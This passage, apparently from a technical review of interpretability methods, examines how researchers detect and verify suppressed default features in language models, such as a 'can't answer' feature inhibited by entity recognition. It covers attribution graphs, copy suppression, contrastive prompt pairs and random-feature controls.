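Researchers can also study the weights between features, which stay the same whether or not the features are active. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a "virtual weight" between two features from the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. In principle, this would reveal a negative connection from a recognition feature to a "can't answer" feature without relying on any particular prompt.

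Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight between them. This weight can be large even if the two features are never active together and the connection never affects the model. For example, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of the features with the strongest virtual weights to it have no clear relation to games.

To remove these spurious connections, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. If $i$ is the source, $j$ the target, $a$ a feature's activation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over a large body of text, the adjusted weight is

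$$V^{\text{adjusted}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}.$$

More of the connections that remained after filtering made sense, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition poorly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the filter discards the connection.

The result can be perverse, as the invented example shows. Suppose half the questions in a set are about unknown people, with $k = 0$ and $c = 3$, and the other half are about famous people. The virtual weight from recognition to the "can't answer" feature is −1.

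| Recognition of famous people | Activation of "can't answer" for famous people | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ($k = 5$) | 0 | 0 |
| Weak ($k = 2$) | 1 | −0.5 |

In the second row, $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ is 1 and $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ is 2, which gives the factor of 0.5. Strong recognition suppresses the default completely and gets a weight of zero, the same weight as two unrelated features that never occur together. Weak recognition leaves the default partly active and gets a larger weight.

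The overlap reported in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is weak evidence that co-occurrence captures most causal connections. Kendiukhov removed features from models of gene activity in individual cells and recorded which later features changed. Between 91% and 95% of the changed features also appeared as targets in a separate graph of features that tend to be active together, which Kendiukhov takes as validation of both methods. But that graph included 89% to 95% of all the features in the layers concerned, so features picked at random would have overlapped with it about as often.

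### Suppression through attention

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they can make suppression look like missing excitation. Suppose a feature depends on information from a name earlier in the text. The name can supply 10 units, and an attention head that gives the name 80% of its attention passes on 8. If another feature lowers that share to 10%, only 1 unit arrives. A graph of this prompt would contain an edge of +1 from the name, but no edge for the other feature's effect on attention, which removed the other 7 units, because the graph takes the 10% as given.

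Ferrando and colleagues found this kind of influence in Gemma, where raising the "unknown" feature reduced attention to a name. The same kind of influence may also explain Haiku's delayed refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which fixed attention made their graphs "essentially useless". In one, Haiku chose "B", the option for 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on text after "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer. Graphs with fixed attention can also miss the reason a model rejected an answer.

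### Ablation can silence the suppressor too

Removing a component and running the model again avoids the problem of small changes. But the result is easy to interpret only if the rest of the network works as it did before, and often it doesn't. When later components compensate for a removal, researchers call it self-repair.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of this compensation to a form of suppression in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The paper studied one attention head, L10H7. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

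The head's weights suggest that, for most words, it attends to the token the model is predicting and suppresses it. McDougall and colleagues calculated the effect the head would have if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. They also calculated the head's attention scores and found that, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the token the model was predicting received the highest score.

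To measure how much of the head's role this explains, they removed everything it does except copy suppression. They kept only its negative effect on the tokens it attended to, and only for the 5% of preceding tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then calculated

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{direct effect removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence from the model's original predictions on ordinary web text, which measures how much the probabilities changed. The 76.9% is therefore the share of this head's direct effect on the predictions that remains when only copy suppression is left. It doesn't measure how often the head suppresses a word, or how much of GPT-2's behaviour depends on suppression.

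Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head responds to the prediction it suppresses. If researchers remove the component that was copying "love", the head has nothing left to suppress. Suppose the copying component adds 10 to the logit for "love" and the head subtracts 4, for a total of 6. Removing the copying component also removes the −4, so the total falls by only 6, to 0, although the component had contributed 10. Holding attention fixed would hide this response, because the head would keep attending to "love" even after the copying component was removed.

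McDougall and colleagues measured the effect on sentences that lack a final name. In one, John and Mary visit a shop, and the text breaks off just before naming the person who receives some milk from Mary. The model completes it with "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output, while L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, partly suppress it. The researchers ablated the three copying heads and measured how much each later head contributed to the gap between the logits for "John" and "Mary" before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. A head's share of the self-repair is

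$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers all the later components. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39%. This is a share of the compensation, not of the damage, so it doesn't mean that the model recovered 39% of what it had lost. It also applies only to this task. Other heads contributed to the repair in a different way, by copying "John" more strongly once the main copying heads were gone.

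Suppressors can also compensate for each other. When researchers ablate L10H7, the tokens it would have suppressed remain strongly predicted, and L11H10 often suppresses them instead. A similar arrangement could hide a suppressed default. Suppose that, in the invented example, a group of "known entity" features and a group of "known answer" features each subtract 4 from the "can't answer" feature's input of 3. Removing either group leaves a sum of −1, so the feature stays at zero. Removing both brings it back to 3. A researcher who tested the groups one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

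Dismissing a suppressor because one ablation had no effect is therefore risky. McDougall and colleagues add that methods that look only for components supporting the right answer may miss negative ones, such as the two heads that lower the logit for "John".

The evidence for copy suppression is strongest in GPT-2 Small. The researchers also found signs of it in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

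### Signs that disappear or reverse

A method can detect a suppressor without identifying it as one. Hesse and colleagues note that many attribution methods give only the size of an influence, so their results don't distinguish excitation from inhibition.

In other cases the sign is there but has the opposite meaning from the usual one. In the study of cell models, Kendiukhov set one feature at a time to zero in two models, Geneformer and scGPT, and recorded the change in each later feature:

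$$\Delta = a_{\text{target}}(\text{source removed}) - a_{\text{target}}(\text{source intact}).$$

The paper calls a connection inhibitory when $\Delta$ is negative, meaning that removing the source makes the target less active. Such a connection is usually called excitatory, because the source increases the target's activity, and an attribution graph would give it a positive edge. If the target stays active and nothing else changes, removing a source with an edge of $A$ changes the target by $-A$, so the two conventions have opposite signs.

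The paper's headline finding of 65% to 89% "inhibitory dominance" therefore means that most of the connections it found are supportive. This is consistent with the paper's own interpretation that later features depend on earlier ones. For example, it describes a DNA repair feature as driving a DNA damage response feature, although it labels the connection inhibitory. The connections that suggest suppression are the ones it calls excitatory, where the target becomes more active when the source is removed. These make up about 20% of the 52,116 connections in the main Geneformer analysis and about 34% of those in scGPT.

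These shares are a rough guide to how common suppression is. They could be too low, because Kendiukhov removed only one feature at a time, and a feature with two strong suppressors may stay inactive when one of them is removed. They could also be too high, because the sparse autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. If removing a source makes one feature drop out of the top 32, another can take its place without having been suppressed in the model itself.

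The measurements also combine every step between the source and the target, which can hide disinhibition. In the invented example, removing recognition makes the model less likely to answer the question about the famous person. Recognition promotes the answer by suppressing the "can't answer" feature, but it would seem to promote the answer directly if a researcher measured only the start and end of that chain. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the "can't answer" feature itself.

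## What it took to find and confirm the suppressed components

Before researchers can measure a silent feature, they have to pick it out from tens of millions of others that are also at zero. They found Haiku's "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt on which the default took effect with a closely matched one on which it did not. Ameisen and colleagues expect such contrastive pairs to be key to many future circuit analyses.

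### Working through a contrastive pair

For Haiku's default to decline, the procedure comes down to four steps.

1. Choose two prompts that differ as little as possible, only one of which triggers the default. The questions about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan have the same wording, format and first name.
2. Record the active features on both prompts, and list those that are active on only one or much weaker on one. Only a few hundred features are active on each token, so a person can read through the list.
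3. Take the features that are active for Batkin but silent for Jordan, and add them to the Jordan graph as targets.
4. Trace the input to each target backwards, and look for large negative edges.

The third step adds little computation. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for building attribution graphs. It explains that one backward pass from a feature's pre-activation, its input before the ReLU, gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that input. Ten silent features therefore need ten extra passes. Starting at the pre-activation avoids the ReLU, which would block a pass from a silent feature's output.

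In the fourth step, researchers also need to check the positive edges. The feature is suppressed if these edges alone would have activated it. If they are much weaker for Jordan than for Batkin, at least part of the feature's inactivity comes from missing excitation.

Comparing a pair of prompts works better the more closely they match. The experiment on injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B has the closest match, because the text is identical and only the injected vector differs. The plain and disguised requests for a weapon differ in almost every word, so many features will differ for reasons unrelated to refusal.

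Ferrando and colleagues compared thousands of names, rather than two, in Gemma 2, so accidental differences between individual names mattered less. But they used the comparison only to find features that were active for one group of names, and did not trace what kept those features inactive for the other.

### The researcher has to suspect what is missing

To build a contrastive pair, researchers need some idea of what the suppressed component does. Lindsey and colleagues had seen Haiku apologise for not knowing Batkin's sport, so they knew the model could give this reply and which prompt would produce it. If a default is suppressed on every prompt researchers try, they have nothing to compare.

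Comparing a pair of prompts also can't reveal anything that is inactive on both. If Haiku had a tendency to ask for clarification, and the one-word limit suppressed it for both Batkin and Jordan, comparing the two questions would not reveal that tendency.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, raise the same problem. They point out that for many interesting behaviours, researchers may have no hypothesis from which to build pairs. Their own method shows what a pair contributes. They looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", and gave each neuron the score

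$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt under study, $v(x')$ is its activation on the matched prompt, and $m$ is the output of interest, here the difference between the logits of the two verbs.

The same formula would detect the silent feature in the invented example. The "can't answer" feature is 0 for the famous person and 3 for the unknown one, and each unit of it adds 1 to the logit for "I". If $m$ is that logit, the score is (0 − 3) × 1 = −3. When there is no matched prompt, Arora and colleagues replace $v(x')$ with zero, which makes the score 0.

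However, the formula doesn't reveal what silenced the feature, because the gradient for recognition is still zero.

Integrated gradients, a slower method from the same paper, does better on this example because it averages the gradient over a range of values. As recognition rises from 0 to 5, the gradient is −1 until recognition reaches 3, and 0 after that. The average is −0.6, so the score is 5 × (−0.6) = −3, which is the true effect. With the ten steps that Arora and colleagues used, the estimate would be −2.5. The method would work even without a pair, because the range would still start at zero.

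Arora and colleagues found that, on verb agreement, a faster method that needs only one backward pass beat integrated gradients in almost every setting. But this method treats each neuron's response as fixed in its current state, so it should largely miss a component's influence on another that is strongly suppressed. The verb task was not designed to include a silenced default, and the ranking might change on a task that has one.

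### Five checks for a claim of suppression

A negative edge to a silent feature only identifies a candidate for a suppressed default. We should want evidence on five points before accepting that the default explains a reply.

A suppressed default component should be active in the contrast case; otherwise there is no evidence that it is on by default. Where it is inactive, the proposed suppressor should be giving it negative input. Removing the suppressor should reactivate the component, whose activity should then change the output. The same interventions on matched control features should not have these effects.

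When researchers remove a suppressor, they need to measure separately whether the silent component revives and whether the output changes. They can't tell from the output alone whether the suppressor acted through that component, or from the component alone whether it matters to the output. The best way to remove a suppressor is to set it to zero or to its value in the contrast case, not to a negative value.

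The table applies the checks to the five main cases.

| | Haiku, familiar names | Gemma 2 2B, unknown names | Ten chat models, unanswerable questions | Gemma 3 27B, injected concepts | Haiku, delayed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Declining to answer | None shown | None shown | Answering "No" | None; refusal needs signs of harm |
| Proposed suppressor | Features for familiar names and known answers | None shown; perhaps the "known" feature | None; components compete at the output | Evidence carriers | None found |
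| Active in the contrast case? | Yes | Yes, for many unknown names | Abstention signal present in both kinds of case | Yes | Yes, on the plain request |
| Negative input from the suppressor? | Yes | Not tested | Not measured | Yes | Not reported |
| Does removing the suppressor revive it? | Yes, with strong inhibition | Not tested | No; removing components that favour answers mostly led to more answers | Yes | No suppressor to remove; added excitation revived it |
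| Does the component change the output? | Mostly, at high strengths | Yes when steered strongly, little at natural strength | Yes, when amplified moderately | Yes | Yes, at high strength |
| Do matched controls fail? | No random control reported | Mostly | Controls only for removal | Yes, for the carriers' effect on the gate | Related features had little effect |
| Left unexplained | Why steering had to be so strong | What keeps the "unknown" feature off for known names | Whether silenced features weaken the abstention signal | Detection that remains after restoring the gates | Why a second disguise led to an immediate refusal |

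The Gemma 3 case comes closest to passing all five, falling short only in how much the circuit explains. Macar and colleagues measured the gates as well as the reply, used feature values that occur in the experiment's own runs, and showed that ablating weakly connected features left the top gate almost unchanged.

The evidence for Haiku's default is good on the first four checks, with reservations about steering strength, but there is no control with random features. In Gemma 2, random controls support the effect of the "unknown" feature, but nobody has tested whether anything suppresses it.

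The results in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* fail the check on revival, but the units it studies are so large that suppression could still be happening inside them. The delayed refusal is the only case where researchers started with a silent component and found a better explanation than a suppressor.

### What random features can do

The missing control for Haiku matters because random interventions can easily stop a model from giving an answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured how often this happens in Gemma 2 2B. They automatically grouped features by how each one responded to a few short prompts about related concepts, then used the groups to replace one answer with another.

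For example, the model named Indianapolis as the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. To change the answer to Saint Paul, the researchers multiplied the features labelled for Indiana and its capital by −2 and the features for Minnesota and its capital by 20. They compared each swap with three random sets of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number of features in each layer.

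| Type of question | Original answer disappeared: labelled features | Original answer disappeared: random features | New answer appeared: labelled features | New answer appeared: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

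The random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did in three of the four subjects, but almost never produced the intended new answer. Birardi and Paulo conclude that disrupting the model is enough to remove an answer, but producing a particular one requires features that carry the right information.

They attribute the lost answers to the features they turned down. However, the random interventions also amplified other features twentyfold, which could have caused much of the damage. Runs that only turned features down would show whether random ablation is really so effective.

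The labelled features' advantage over random features is better established for producing new answers. When the researchers chose the best combination of groups and adjusted the strength for each swap, the labelled features produced the intended answer in 72.8% of swaps between states, 77.8% between books, 41.7% between companies and 18.9% between painters. Random features reached at most 7.6%, even with adjusted strengths.

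Two of the figures for the random features are inconsistent. Random features produced the new capital in 4.6% of runs at the standard strength, but in only 0.7% of swaps when the researchers kept the best of several attempts, including those at the standard strength. The second rate should be at least as high as the first. Both are far below the rate for labelled features.

When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited Haiku's "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, "Basketball" was sometimes replaced by words such as "Hypothetical". Haiku lost the right answer but gave no clear apology, and random features often produce this kind of result in Gemma 2. Haiku's refusal to name a paper by Karpathy is better evidence, because the hypothesis specifically predicts that Haiku will decline to answer.

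The opposite intervention needs a random control even more. On the Batkin prompt, the features that promote the names of sports are already active, so any disturbance that weakens the apology might make Haiku guess a sport. Raising the recognition features did produce a guess, but without that control we can't tell how much of the effect was specific to recognition.

A suitable control would steer random features at the same layers and token positions, with the same total effect on the residual stream. For the inhibition tests, the random features would also need to be active on the prompt, because multiplying an activation of zero changes nothing. Features chosen at random from the whole set would almost always have no effect, so any real suppressor would look impressive by comparison.

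Birardi and Paulo also had to correct a control that used information it was meant to exclude. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" for prompts about each of the 49 states other than Texas, and compared their groups with unlabelled sets containing the most influential features in the graph. In an early version, the control still used the group labels to choose which features to steer, and it succeeded for 63% to 82% of states. Once they removed the labels, the success rate fell to between 2% and 12%.

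In the same test, 22 features grouped by hand succeeded for 38 states, and the automatic groups succeeded for 40. Shuffling the labels on the hand-grouped features reduced their successes to zero. This is encouraging for the Haiku study, where researchers also grouped features by hand, although features for a state and its capital are probably easier to label than features for not knowing an answer.

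### Searching without a suspect

Ameisen and colleagues want a way to find features that were silent but could have been active under slightly different conditions. They suggest ablating active features and listing the inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. If $h_t$ is the pre-activation of an inactive feature, $\theta_t$ is its threshold and $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge from an active feature $s$, then, counting direct effects only, the inactive feature belongs on the list when

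$$h_t \le \theta_t < h_t - A_{s \to t}.$$

In the invented example, the "can't answer" feature has a pre-activation of −2 and a threshold of 0. Removing the −5 edge from recognition raises the pre-activation to 3, which is above the threshold, so the feature goes on the list.

Ablating each active feature in turn would take 235 runs at a token with 235 active features, even with millions of silent features, and each run would show every feature that had switched on. But single ablations could miss features that several others suppress together. Haiku seems to represent familiarity with many features, and removing any one of them might leave the "can't answer" features at zero. Testing every pair of the 235 features would take 27,495 runs, and testing larger combinations would quickly become impractical.

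The list would also include features that were near their thresholds but had no effect on the reply, so researchers would still have to activate each candidate and check whether the output changes.

Ameisen and colleagues only propose this search, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on a known suppressor. The Jordan prompt would be an obvious first test, since a useful method should list the "can't answer" features without using the Batkin prompt.

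Macar and colleagues ran a related search in the other direction. They started from the top gate in Gemma 3 27B and looked for the earlier features whose ablation most increased the gate's activity. These were the strongest evidence carriers. (Confusingly, the paper uses "suppressors" for features with the opposite effect, whose ablation makes the gate less active.) This method works well for finding what suppresses a known component, but it doesn't help researchers find the component itself.

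Mazur and colleagues found the suppressor of cat features in an image model by following negative edges in their graphs. Each graph starts from a chosen feature instead of the model's output, so the chosen feature can be inactive.

Finding the suppressed components required less of a hypothesis than designing a contrastive pair does, but it took considerable work. Across all their case studies, the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, and each graph could take around 40 minutes on a powerful GPU. They also had to choose the cat feature as a target before they could find what suppressed it.

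The test of that suppressor leaves two of the five checks open. The researchers judged the final images, so we can't tell whether inverting the suppressor revived the cat features without producing a visible cat. They say the graph predicts the lack of cats, because other features carry the idea of a dog. That may be right, but it makes it hard to count the missing cats as evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers also didn't invert a random feature as a control.

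A separate experiment in the same study did compare ways of choosing features. Image models often give unusually coloured objects the wrong colour, such as drawing a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Mazur and colleagues corrected this by suppressing a feature for red and three others. The requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images when the three came from an attribution graph, and in 76.7% when they were features often active together with the red feature. The difference was not statistically significant, but suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object less often.

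Those three features supported the red one, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would find a suppressor.

Finding suppression through attention requires a different search. The method from Kamath and colleagues covers every position in the text, including those a head did not attend to, but researchers still have to pick out the important negative contributions by hand.

The method has been tested on several tasks, but not on a known suppressor of a default. Gemma 2 would be a good test because Ferrando and colleagues showed that raising its "unknown" feature reduces attention to a name. If the method works, it should find that feature among the largest negative contributions.

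A test by Kamath and colleagues also suggests why removing a suppressor may not restore what it suppressed. Haiku completes a passage about "Aunt Sally" by repeating "Sally" after a later "Aunt". To stop this, the researchers had to change the attention scores of about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads attend to the name once earlier ones stop, an effect known as self-repair.

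### What outside researchers can test now

The library that Hanna and colleagues released makes much of this work possible on open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It records which features are active on any prompt and can set a feature to a chosen value at a particular layer and token. With little new software, researchers could use it to compare a contrastive pair and test whether removing a suppressor reactivates a silent feature.

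The graphs start from the most likely next tokens, or from a quantity such as the difference between two logits. Hanna and colleagues don't describe a way to start from an inactive feature, so tracing its negative input would probably take extra code. As of their November 2025 paper on the library, they had also not yet added a way to explain attention patterns.

The choice of model may be a bigger obstacle. The library includes transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B answers most questions about unknown entities, and the Qwen3 models that Kazei tested on general factual questions almost never refused, so neither is a promising place to look for a strong default to decline. Llama 3.2 3B refuses much more readily, but to study it with this library, researchers would first have to find or train transcoders for it.
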